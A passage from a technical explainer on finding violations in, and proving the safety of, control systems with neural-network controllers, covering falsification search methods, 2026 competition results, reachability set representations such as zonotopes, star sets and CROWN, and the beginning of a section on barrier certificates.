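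The cruise control car with the faulty controller, which always commands +1 m/s², is a simple case. The lead car's braking is fixed, so the search covers only the starting positions and speeds. Its first four runs might look like this (ignoring drag):

| Run | Lead position (m) | Own position (m) | Lead speed (m/s) | Own speed (m/s) | ρ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.5 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 10.3 |
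| 2 | 94 | 10.5 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 97 | 10.8 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 90.2 | 10.9 | 32.05 | 30.15 | −0.5 |

Run 3 has a higher ρ than run 2, so the program goes back to run 2 and tries another direction. Run 4 breaks the distance rule. This example is unusually easy because moving the lead car closer always lowers ρ. In most systems, ρ has local minima, where every small change to the input raises ρ even though a more distant input would cause a violation.

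### Choosing the next input

Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current input and always accepts an improvement. It accepts a change that raises ρ by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T, called the temperature, shrinks during the search. Run 3's ρ was 2.7 higher than run 2's, so the program would accept it about 41% of the time at T = 3 and about 0.5% of the time at T = 0.5. Accepting worse inputs early on helps the search escape local minima. S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox from 2011, often uses this rule.

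CMA-ES draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by ρ, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the best ones. ForeSee, a tool built on the 2010 toolbox Breach, combines CMA-ES with a tree search that selects which part of the formula to try to violate.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the values of ρ found so far. The model predicts ρ for untried inputs, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The program then simulates an input where the predicted ρ is low or the uncertainty is high. The extra computation per step is worthwhile when each simulation is slow. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, includes Bayesian optimisation.

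Reinforcement learning builds the input piece by piece during the run. In CRLFal, one network takes the current state and sets the next input, and a second network estimates the future reward. The reward measures how much the latest stretch of the run contributed to a violation, so the networks get feedback before the run ends.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) describes VerifAI, a toolkit from 2019, as extending falsification to systems with machine-learning components by sampling structured scenarios. A scenario might give ranges for the positions of other cars and the time of day.

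### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools with plain random sampling. Each tool ran ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The table gives the number of trials that found a violation and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials. All tools in the table used the same fixed signal shapes.

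| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) |
| The last two of five cars keep returning to a gap of at least 8 for 5 s | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) |

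ARIsTEO fits a fast substitute model to a few simulations, searches that model, and checks each suspected violation on the original model. ATheNA uses simulated annealing on a mixture of ρ and a score that an engineer writes by hand.

Random sampling found a violation in all ten trials for 15 of the 29 requirements, so about half the benchmark hardly tests whether a clever search helps. CRLFal did best on the two models for which it submitted results, a car's automatic transmission and the five cars, but Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner because several tools covered only some requirements and some had to be tuned for each requirement.

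GLLMPro, the most unusual of the new tools, uses GPT-5 to propose inputs. Its prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the signals, and the values of ρ so far. In all ten trials, its first simulation broke the speed limit in the table's first row. The signal names identify one input as a throttle and the other as a brake, so full throttle is an obvious first guess. The transmission benchmark has also been public for about a decade, so GPT-5 may have seen it in training. On a convoluted requirement about the gaps between the five cars, GLLMPro succeeded in seven of ten trials and needed 251 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in all ten with an average of 37.

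The organisers rerun the claimed violations, and some failed this check. FalCAuN, which learns a finite-state model of the system, evaluates formulas only at separate points in time, so a violation it reports may not be one on the full signal. ARIsTEO kept a throttle angle just below a forbidden 61.2 degrees, but the results file rounded the angle to exactly 61.2 and the checker rejected it.

### When the value misleads the search

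The value of a compound formula ignores units, which can misdirect a search. Under one transmission requirement, if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. The formula's value is the larger of two numbers: the highest engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the highest car speed in the first four seconds. A run violates the requirement only when both are negative.

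Suppose run A reaches 3,500 rpm and a car speed of 34, and run B reaches 3,450 rpm and a car speed of 5. Run A has the value max(500, 1) = 500 and run B has max(450, 30) = 450, so the search continues from B, although B is far from the speed limit. Dividing engine speed by 5,000 and car speed by 120 gives 0.1 for A and 0.25 for B, which reverses the order. ForeSee chooses a sequence of sub-formulas to work on, so it never has to compare rpm with speed.

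The table's third row has the same structure, and there both ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser did worse than random sampling. The Bayesian optimiser succeeded in six trials. Bad scaling is a plausible cause, but ARIsTEO's substitute model may also have been poor, and Ψ-TaLiRo spread a total of 1,500 simulations over all ten transmission requirements.

A flat value gives the search no direction. Another transmission requirement says that the gearbox, after shifting into first gear, must stay there for 2.5 seconds. Gears are whole numbers, so most small changes to the throttle leave ρ unchanged. For this requirement, the ATheNA experiments gave ρ a weight of zero and relied entirely on a hand-written score, which rewarded throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50% in turn. When tools could choose their own signal shapes, ATheNA found a violation in five trials, random sampling in one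 and ARIsTEO in none. For the same requirement on fourth gear, also with a weight of zero, ATheNA found no violations, while random sampling found one in three trials and ARIsTEO in ten.

The signal shape mattered even more than the search rule here. With the fixed shape, in which the pedals change at most every five seconds, random sampling found a run that broke the first-gear requirement in all ten trials, after about 20 simulations on average.

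### What neural networks change

A falsifier that only needs a simulator can run on a neural controller without modification. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) ran one such falsifier, S-TaLiRo, on three systems (an engine's fuel control, a wind turbine and a steam condenser), each with a conventional controller and with one trained by reinforcement learning. They ran 30 searches for each requirement, with up to 300 simulations per search. On average, 26.25 of the 30 searches found a violation under conventional control and 18.25 under learned control. S-TaLiRo falsified seven of the eight requirements for the conventional controllers and five for the learned ones (a results table in the same paper lists eight and six).

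Yusuf and Gaaloul report search times only for the steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. With the conventional controller, S-TaLiRo found a violation in all 30 searches, taking 0.2 seconds on average. With four learned controllers, it found a violation in 24 to 29 searches and took 73.9 seconds on average.

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that learned controllers are harder to verify because they are more complex, but the same numbers would appear if the learned controllers met the requirement more often. A search that succeeds in 0.2 seconds has probably tried very few inputs, which suggests that the conventional controller violates the requirement almost everywhere. Search time also depends on both the number of simulations and how long each one takes. Randomly sampling inputs for both versions would have helped to separate these explanations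 by estimating what share of inputs breaks each controller. The ARCH-COMP benchmark has the same pressure requirement with a recurrent neural network as controller, and no tool falsified it in 2026, which could likewise mean either that violations are hard to find because the controller is complex or that it rarely or never violates the requirement.

Some neural controllers are easy to falsify. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, a neural controller has to settle a levitating magnet near its target each time the target changes. Under the fixed signal shape, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials. The tolerance includes a percentage of the target value, and when the organisers raised that percentage from 3% to 4%, random sampling found a violation in only four trials.

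### Splitting the search between the car and its camera

A network that reads camera images creates a much larger search space. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, and most combinations look like noise. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia therefore search the vehicle and the network separately and pass results between the two searches (*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, 2017).

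Their example is an emergency brake that must keep a car at least a set distance from an obstacle. An image classifier decides whether there is an obstacle ahead. The method first replaces the classifier with two imaginary ones, one that is always right and one that is always wrong, and uses Breach to find which starting speeds and distances are safe with each. Starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one form the region of uncertainty, which is the only region where the classifier's behaviour affects safety.

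Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s², and must stay at least 5 m from a stationary obstacle for 5 seconds. Stopping takes 20²/(2 · 8) = 25 m, so with a perfect classifier the car is safe if it starts at least 30 m away. If the classifier never detects the obstacle, the car travels 100 m in that time, so it is safe only if it starts at least 105 m away. The region of uncertainty runs from 30 to 105 m, and engineers can ignore pictures of obstacles at other distances.

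The second search is for pictures from this region that the classifier gets wrong. Dreossi and colleagues place a car on a photograph of a desert road and vary its sideways position, its distance and the brightness rather than individual pixels. This reduces the search to three numbers between 0 and 1. They cover the resulting cube evenly with sequences such as Halton's. In the first dimension, its values come from writing 1, 2, 3, … in base 2 and mirroring the digits behind the point, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, …. Each further dimension uses another prime as its base. They then interpolate between the samples to map where the classifier fails.

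They tried this on two image networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, with 1,000 sampled pictures. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data contained few of them. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes, but one was surrounded by correct answers, so a coarser sample could easily have missed it. On 300 further pictures, the maps did not match the real networks' results 8.7% of the time for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3.

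A single misclassified picture does not necessarily cause a crash. In the worked example, a car that starts 60 m away can drive for another 1.5 seconds before it must brake. At ten pictures per second, the classifier would have to miss the obstacle about 15 times in a row. The method therefore sends the suspicious cases back to the first search, which simulates the complete system with the real classifier. An error in the map can waste simulations or cause the search to miss a failure, but it cannot make the method report a violation that does not occur in the model.

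### Discarding safe branches first

RampoNN speeds up falsification by proving parts of the search space safe and searching only the rest. The controllers it checks are ordinary programs with if-then branches, and it uses neural networks to model the physics and the requirement. If a program has four branches and runs ten times, it can follow about a million (4¹⁰) different sequences of branches.

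RampoNN first computes the range of commands that each branch of the program can produce. In a program for a water tank, for example, the branch for levels between 5 and 7 opens the inlet at a rate between 0 and 1. RampoNN then computes bounds on ρ for all runs that start from the initial states and follow a given sequence of branches. If the lower bound is positive, it discards every continuation of that sequence. If the bounds lie on both sides of zero, it extends the sequence by another step. S-TaLiRo then searches the sequences that remain uncertain at the end.

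This helps only if the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues use networks built from Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients directly bound their values. For water-tank models with about 3.2 million parameters, the computed set of next states was 150% larger than the set found by sampling. For a ReLU network of similar size, the computed set was about 21,900% larger. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks discarded almost nothing.

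Tsujio and colleagues report that their method speeds up the search by up to 98.27%. Within a three-hour limit, it was the only method to find violations in a car engine model at ten steps. The comparison puts S-TaLiRo at some disadvantage, because the aim was to list all dangerous branch sequences rather than find just one, so S-TaLiRo had to search each group of sequences separately.

They also used RampoNN to debug an engine controller. It found a fault in the first version in 40 seconds. The second version added a safety mode, and RampoNN found a new fault in the switch to that mode in about a minute. It found none in the third version after 17 minutes. However, they list that same version as the program for their engine benchmark, where they report violations at ten steps, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The discarded branches are safe only if the assumed error bound for the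 physics network is correct. The search found no violation in the uncertain branches, but this does not prove them safe.

### Does a failed search show that the system is safe?

Random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA together ran 45,000 simulations (30 trials of 1,500) on the speed limit of 120 without finding a violation, while GLLMPro found one at once. The violating input probably holds the throttle down and leaves the brake alone, which is the behavior ATheNA's hand-written score rewards. Eight numbers define the input over 20 seconds, four for each pedal. If each had to lie in the outermost quarter of its range, only one random input in 4⁸ = 65,536 would qualify.

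Engineers can also measure how much of the system's behaviour the search has exercised. For a neural controller, the search might record which neurons have been active and favour inputs that activate new ones. FalsifAI, a 2022 tool, guides falsification with coverage criteria that account for time, because the controller's network runs at every control step. Coverage can show that a search has been repetitive, and it still gives the search a direction when ρ is flat. However, it does not prove safety. By the simplest measure, two inputs could cover a whole ReLU network if one switched every neuron on and the other switched every neuron off. In a network of 100 neurons, that would test two of 2¹⁰⁰ on/off combinations.

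If N independent random runs all satisfy the requirement, then with 95% confidence the share of violating inputs is below about 3/N. None of the 15,000 random runs broke the speed limit, so the bound in that case is one in 5,000. But that bound applies to random pedal movements, and real drivers hold the throttle down far more often than random signals do. The formula also doesn't apply to guided searches, because each input depends on earlier results.

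Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, is designed both to guide the search and to bound the share of the input space that violates the requirement. It divides the space into regions and fits a statistical model of ρ in each to estimate that share, so its bounds depend on how well the models fit. For the five-car requirement in the table's last row, Part-X found no violation and gave a 95% upper bound of zero, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight trials. The reported upper bound is also zero for a requirement on second gear, even though Part-X found violations of it in all ten trials. Random sampling took 74 simulations on average to break that requirement, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate it. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without analysing them in depth.

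## Can it be proved that no run breaks the requirement within a fixed time?

A search can miss a rare violation because it tries one input at a time. Reachability analysis covers every run at once by enclosing the reachable set, which is all the states the system could be in, at every moment up to the time limit.

### One control period at a time

For the cruise control car, the calculation looks like this:

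1. Enclose the starting states. The benchmark's ranges already form a box, in which the distance is between 79 and 100 m, the lead car's speed between 32 and 32.2 m/s, and the follower's between 30 and 30.2 m/s.
2. Bound the network's output over the box. Suppose a tool can show that every command lies between −0.5 and +0.3 m/s².
3. Enclose the plant's motion over the next 0.1 seconds, for every start in the box and every command in that range. The lead car pulls away at about 2 m/s, so the distance grows by about 0.2 m, and the follower's speed changes by less than 0.01 m/s.
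4. Take the enclosure at the end of the period as the new starting set and repeat, for fifty periods in all.
5. Compare every enclosure with the unsafe set. In the first period the distance is at least 79 m and the rule asks for at most 52.3 m, so no run can break it there.

The enclosure in step 3 has to cover every moment of the period, because a violation could begin and end between two commands.

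If the requirement is to reach a goal rather than avoid a danger, the whole enclosure must fit inside the goal. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a simple car has ten seconds to reach a small region, and simulated runs get there only at the last moment. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tool JuliaReach had to cut the starting set into 21 boxes and evaluate the result at exactly ten seconds, because an enclosure for the whole final time interval is wider.

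Reachable sets can also confirm violations. The tool CORA first simulates random runs. Ordinary simulations contain numerical errors, so if a run breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes it as a very thin reachable set, which makes a "falsified" result a proof as well.

### Why the computed sets grow

If a system with one state variable follows x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k) and its controller is u = −x, then x(k+1) = 0.9x(k), so any set of states shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step.

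Now suppose a tool keeps only a range for each quantity. If x lies in [−1, 1], then u also lies in [−1, 1], and adding the ranges puts the next state in [−1.1, 1.1]. Reaching the upper end would require x = 1 and u = 1 together, but u is −1 when x is 1. The ranges don't record this dependence, so the computed set grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. After 20 steps, the true set is 0.12 times its original width and the computed set is 6.7 times, so the computed set is 55 times too wide. It is still sound, but it can't be used to prove that the controller keeps the state small.

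The same thing happens between state variables. For example, a plant might turn the point (x₁, x₂) by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, starting from anywhere in an upright square. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the original. After eight steps the square is back where it began, but a tool that draws a new box at every step has one 16 times too wide. The tool can therefore fail to prove the requirement even if its bounds on the network are exact.

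### What each kind of set keeps

The controller u = −x can be written as a network with two ReLU neurons, u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). A verification tool has to bound the neurons' outputs rather than simplifying the expression to −x. Its bound on the next state depends on how much it preserves of the relationship between those outputs and x. In the table, x starts in [−1, 1], and the largest possible next state is 0.9.

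| Method | What it keeps | Bound on the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A range for each quantity | 1.1 |
| Zonotope | Linear dependence on shared variables | 0.95 |
| Polynomial zonotope | Powers and products of shared variables as well | 0.9125 |
| Star set | Linear dependence, plus inequalities between the variables | 0.9 |
| CROWN | A lower and an upper line in terms of the input | 0.9 to 1, depending on a slope |

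A zonotope writes every quantity as a fixed centre plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1. Here x is itself one of these variables, a. On this range, ReLU(x) lies between the parallel lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, so the tool writes it as 0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25e₁, where the new variable e₁ gives the position between the lines. The other neuron becomes −0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25e₂. The next state is then 0.9a + 0.025(e₂ − e₁), which is at most 0.95. Most of the false growth cancels because the state and the command share the variable a. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network.

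Polynomial zonotopes, which CORA uses, can also represent curves. On this range, the parabola 0.5x + 0.5x² is never above ReLU(x) and at most 0.125 below it, so the error band is a quarter as wide as before. The squared terms from the two neurons cancel, leaving 0.9a plus or minus 0.0125.

A star set adds linear inequalities. It replaces the band with a triangle by representing ReLU(x) as a new variable b with b ≥ 0, b ≥ x and b ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. A linear program then finds the largest possible next state, 0.9. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool NNV, which uses star sets and can also compute a network's output exactly. For an exact result, NNV splits a star wherever a neuron's input could have either sign, so that the neuron is linear on each part. The number of stars can double with every such neuron.

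CROWN works backwards from the quantity it has to bound. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rules. For an upper bound on x + 0.1·ReLU(−x) − 0.1·ReLU(x), the neuron with the plus sign needs a line above it and the neuron with the minus sign a line below it. The line above ReLU(−x) is 0.5 − 0.5x. The line below ReLU(x) is sx, where s can be any slope from 0 to 1. Substituting both gives

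next state ≤ (0.95 − 0.1s)·x + 0.05

which is 1 − 0.1s at x = 1. A slope of 0.5 gives 0.95, and a slope of 1 gives the exact 0.9. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the input is left. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, which CROWN finds by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient during training, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of boxes at once.

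Li and colleagues extend this to a whole loop by treating plant and controller as one function, bounding its output by a box, and using that box as the next input. This works well in one dimension, but with several state variables the problem of the turned square returns, because every step ends with an upright box.

In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) enclose each neuron with curves instead of lines. They fit quadratic inequalities to sample points, prove that each inequality holds over the neuron's whole range, and combine them into one optimisation problem that bounds the network's output in a chosen direction. The method can also express relations between neurons, which is impossible with a separate pair of lines for each neuron.

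### Taylor models and the error that stays behind

Most plants are nonlinear, and tools often enclose their motion with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial p plus an error interval I, and the true value always lies within I of the polynomial. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, set out the arithmetic. To add two Taylor models, add the polynomials and add the intervals. To multiply them, use

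(p₁, I₁) × (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, B₁I₂ + B₂I₁ + I₁I₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are ranges that contain p₁ and p₂. For example, let the state be a, with a between −1 and 1 and an error of ±0.01. Its square is a² with an error of ±0.0201, so one multiplication has doubled the error.

The polynomials are usually written in terms of the starting state. After fifty control periods, position and speed are still functions of the same starting values, so the tool keeps the dependence between them without enclosing the states in boxes.

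Unlike the polynomial part, the error interval does not record how the command depends on the state, so errors add up instead of cancelling. In the one-variable system, if the state is p ± 0.01, the command −x is −p ± 0.01 and the next state is 0.9p ± 0.011. Each step multiplies the polynomial part by 0.9 and the error by 1.1. If the polynomial part starts at ±1 and the error at ±0.01, the error becomes the larger of the two at step 23, and the computed set keeps growing from then on.

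Tools handle the error interval in two main ways. Shrink wrapping enlarges the polynomial part until it covers the error, then resets the interval to zero, so that later steps can track the former error as part of the polynomial. The other method gives error terms their own symbols for a while so that they can cancel. Le and colleagues use both methods on a controller that plans its commands by gradient descent at every control step, rather than with a neural network. They treat each descent step as an extra step of the system, which makes the calculation long and the formulas very large. For a pole balanced on a cart, the gradient for a single command is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. They still proved that the system reaches a box around its target from a range of starting states.

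The tool CROWN-Reach combines the two approaches, inserting CROWN's lines for the network into Taylor models for the plant.

### Splitting the starting set

If the computed sets are too wide, a tool can cut the starting set into pieces, analyse each separately and combine the results. In the two-neuron example, cutting [−1, 1] at zero fixes the sign of each neuron's input in each half. Both neurons are then linear, so even a plain zonotope gives the exact answer.

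Splitting the starting interval also helps crude methods. With plain intervals, each piece still widens by a factor of 1.1 per step, but it starts narrow and its centre moves towards zero. With 20 equal pieces, the bound after 20 steps is 0.45, compared with 6.7 without splitting. The true value is 0.12.

The number of analyses rises steeply with the number of variables. Splitting each variable's range into 20 pieces requires 20 analyses for one variable and 64 million for six. The quadrotor benchmark in ARCH-COMP has six uncertain starting values, three positions and three velocities, each between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach could prove the benchmark's requirement only when each value started between −0.004 and 0.004. These smaller ranges form a box a hundredth as wide in each direction as the full set, with a trillionth of its volume. Covering the full set with such boxes, at ten seconds per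 analysis, would take about 300,000 years on one machine.

Tools therefore choose where to cut. CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor requirement by dividing each position range into eight and one of the velocity ranges into two, which makes 1,024 pieces. A tool can also choose automatically, using a rule that Li and colleagues describe. It multiplies the width of each input range by the size of that input's coefficient in the lower line, then cuts the range with the largest product. Suppose the lower line for a car is 0.01 · position − 2 · speed, the position range is 20 m wide, and the speed range is 0.2 m/s wide. The products are 0.2 and 0.4, so the tool cuts the speed range, although the position range is numerically a hundred times as wide.

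### The 2026 results for neural controllers

Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) took part in the July 2026 ARCH-COMP contest for neural controllers. The table gives verdicts and times in seconds for the three that attempted most of the twelve benchmarks.

| Benchmark (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 |
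| Double pendulum, first controller (4) | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | verified, 825 |
| Double pendulum, second controller (4) | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 |
| Quadrotor (12) | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | unknown, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | unknown, 95 | no result | unknown, 7.5 |
| CartPole (4) | verified from a smaller set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | no result |

(CROWN-Reach's CartPole entry appears under the name "Balancing", which is presumably the same benchmark.)

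The fourth tool, immrax, verified the cruise control car in 0.12 seconds, but for a network that reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. Even a controller that does nothing passes this benchmark, so the computed sets can probably be several metres too wide and the proof will still hold.

No tool is best on every problem. CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, which must settle at a given altitude within five seconds, but it could not decide whether the first double pendulum controller meets its requirement. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does, using 225 and 72 pieces respectively. The second pendulum controller was easy for all three tools because it breaks its requirement, for instance when both angles and both angular speeds start at the top of their ranges. The organisers call this controller "more robust", but its requirement is also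 stricter than the first controller's.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on spacecraft docking to its nonlinear requirement, the only one in the contest. The craft's speed must stay below 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance for 40 seconds. The small margin at the start may be a second reason. In the worst starting corner, the craft is 99 m away and moves at 0.396 m/s, only 0.007 m/s below the limit of 0.403 m/s, so a slightly oversized set is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting velocities, which raises the margin to about 0.2 m/s. CORA's sets grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, although its simulated runs looked stable.

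In CartPole, a network must balance a pole on a cart and hold it nearly still between seconds 8 and 10. It issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds passes through the network 500 times, ten times as often as for the cruise control car. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that these frequent commands make the sets too wide. CORA's proof covers starting ranges cut to 40% of their width in all four variables, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

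A "verified" result can also cover less than the benchmark requires. In VerticalCAS, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The requirement must hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose, and with up to three options at each of ten steps, there can be up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The tools instead used a fixed rule for the pilot, either always the middle option or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified safety with the middle option but falsified it with the other, so the middle-option result alone would be misleading. Even where both rules pass, a mixed sequence could in principle be worse, because each choice affects which network gives the next advice.

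The listed times also exclude setting up the tools. The CORA team tuned its parameters for all benchmarks, and the error tolerance in JuliaReach ranges from a billionth to a half. Anyone with a new system would have to repeat some of this tuning.

The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and take at most 12 inputs. The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks and hardware. Four of the five tools from 2025 returned, with essentially unchanged verdicts, and NNV did not. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time for the first double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. In another benchmark, one of two networks was much easier to verify because of how its designers had trained it. Training of this kind may prove more useful than faster tools.

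### Much larger networks, outside the loop

Tools can verify much larger networks in VNN-COMP, the competition for verifying networks on their own. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 3,618 problems with 553 networks, the largest of which has 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN, but takes nearly an hour to verify a quadrotor whose network has three layers of 64 neurons.

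One reason is that the proof must analyse the network repeatedly, fifty times to cover five seconds of cruise control. That network has only 100 neurons, but the plant moves between passes, and any excess width in the bounds from one pass carries into the next. Another reason is that the input sets can be much larger. Many VNN-COMP problems change each pixel of one picture by a tiny amount, such as 1/255 of its range, whereas a vehicle's starting set can span metres. Some VNN-COMP problems include a plant by building its equations into the network, but they check a condition on only a single step.

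Neural networks can be hard to verify even in isolation. One benchmark uses six image classifiers whose designers trained them to be easy to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN left about 5% of 60,000 robustness questions about these classifiers unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

VNN-COMP also compares the tools' answers with one another, which gives some evidence about whether the programs are as sound as the methods they implement. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers, including claimed violations without a valid counterexample. They list one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for Agate, an early prototype with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. They list none for Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. However, comparing answers catches a false proof only if somebody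 finds a counterexample. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

### Checking a whole formula

For a requirement with deadlines, a tool can apply the rules for the robustness value to bounds instead of exact numbers. Each enclosure gives lower and upper bounds on the value of every predicate. The tool combines the lower bounds with the usual minimums and maximums to get a lower bound for the formula, but for "not" it takes the upper bound and changes its sign. Every run has at least the margin given by the final lower bound.

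Suppose the enclosures for seconds 0 to 5 put the car's margin m in these ranges:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest m (m) | 26 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Highest m (m) | 32 | 26 | 18 | 13 | 15 | 20 |

If the enclosures also cover the times between whole seconds and m is never lower there, the formula always[0,5] (m ≥ 0) has a value of at least 5 on every run. For eventually[3,5] (m ≥ 10), the lower bounds on m − 10 at seconds 3, 4 and 5 are −5, −3 and 2, so the value is at least 2. Both values are positive, so all runs satisfy both formulas.

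This method can fail on "eventually" and "or", even when every enclosure is exact. Suppose a condition must hold at second 4 or second 5. Half of the starting states lead to runs that meet it with a margin of 2 at second 4 and miss it by 1 at second 5, and the other half do the reverse. Every run has the value 2, the larger of its two margins. But the lower bound is −1 at each second, so the tool's combined lower bound is also −1 and it has to answer "unknown". This happens because the separate enclosures do not show which states at second 4 lead to which states at second 5.

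Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties of Learning-enabled Control Systems*, keep that link by turning the formula itself into a network. This works because a ReLU neuron can compute minimums and maximums:

min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a)

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

One method chains together copies of the controller and the plant, one pair for each time step, and feeds their states into layers that compute the formula's robustness value. The combined network takes a starting state as input and returns the robustness value of the run that begins there. Its lowest output over the starting set is the lowest robustness value of any run from that set. If the controller and the plant model are both ReLU networks, the combined network is also a ReLU network, and exact star sets can in principle find its lowest output.

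For other kinds of neurons, Hashemi and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the value can change with the starting state. Suppose one run has the value 3, the constant is 2, and every starting state in the surrounding box is at most 1 away from that run's start. Then every run from that box has a value of at least 3 − 2 · 1 = 1. Enough such boxes can cover the starting set, but their number again rises steeply with the number of variables.

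Li and colleagues' rules for combining conditions offer another way to do this. For an "or", α,β-CROWN bounds all the alternatives together and accepts a piece of the starting set as soon as one of them is certain to hold there. If none is, it cuts the piece in two. In the example with two groups of starts, a cut between the groups is enough, because each half then has its own second at which the condition is certain to hold. For an "and", the tool proves each part separately.

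An STL formula over finitely many sampled moments is a combination of this kind. If the moments are whole seconds, the earlier formula always[0,2] (if m < 10 then eventually[0,3] m ≥ 15) has three parts, one for each of seconds 0, 1 and 2. The part for second 0 requires m ≥ 10 at second 0 or m ≥ 15 at one of seconds 0 to 3. The tool returns only a verdict, but it can also establish a margin. To show that every run has a value above 2, one subtracts 2 from each predicate's value and uses the tool to prove the stricter formula.

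A proof that chains copies of a discrete-time model covers only the sampled moments. Extending it to the time between them requires either a limit on how fast the signal can change, as in the argument by Fainekos and Pappas, or enclosures that cover whole control periods. If the plant model is itself a trained network, as in the exact version of the 2023 method, the proof applies only to that network. Extending it to the physical equations also requires a bound on the network's error relative to them, which can build up over the steps of a run as the errors in a reachable set do.

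## Can safety be proved with no time limit?

Step-by-step reachability proves safety only for the control periods the tool has computed. Shen and Chou (2026) point out in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that over-approximation error can build up over long horizons, so computing more periods may not help. A controller can also pass a five-second proof and fail soon afterwards, like the follower that holds its speed.

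Safety can be proved with no time limit by finding an invariant, which is a set of states that no run can leave. If the invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe forever. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to check that the state moves inwards everywhere on the set's boundary, without following runs through time.

The model must also stay realistic over unlimited time. In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car brakes with a constant command, so after about 16 seconds it stops and then drives backwards. A proof without a time limit would need a different assumption about the lead car.

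### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is zero on the boundary of such a set. Tuncali and colleagues give three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0.

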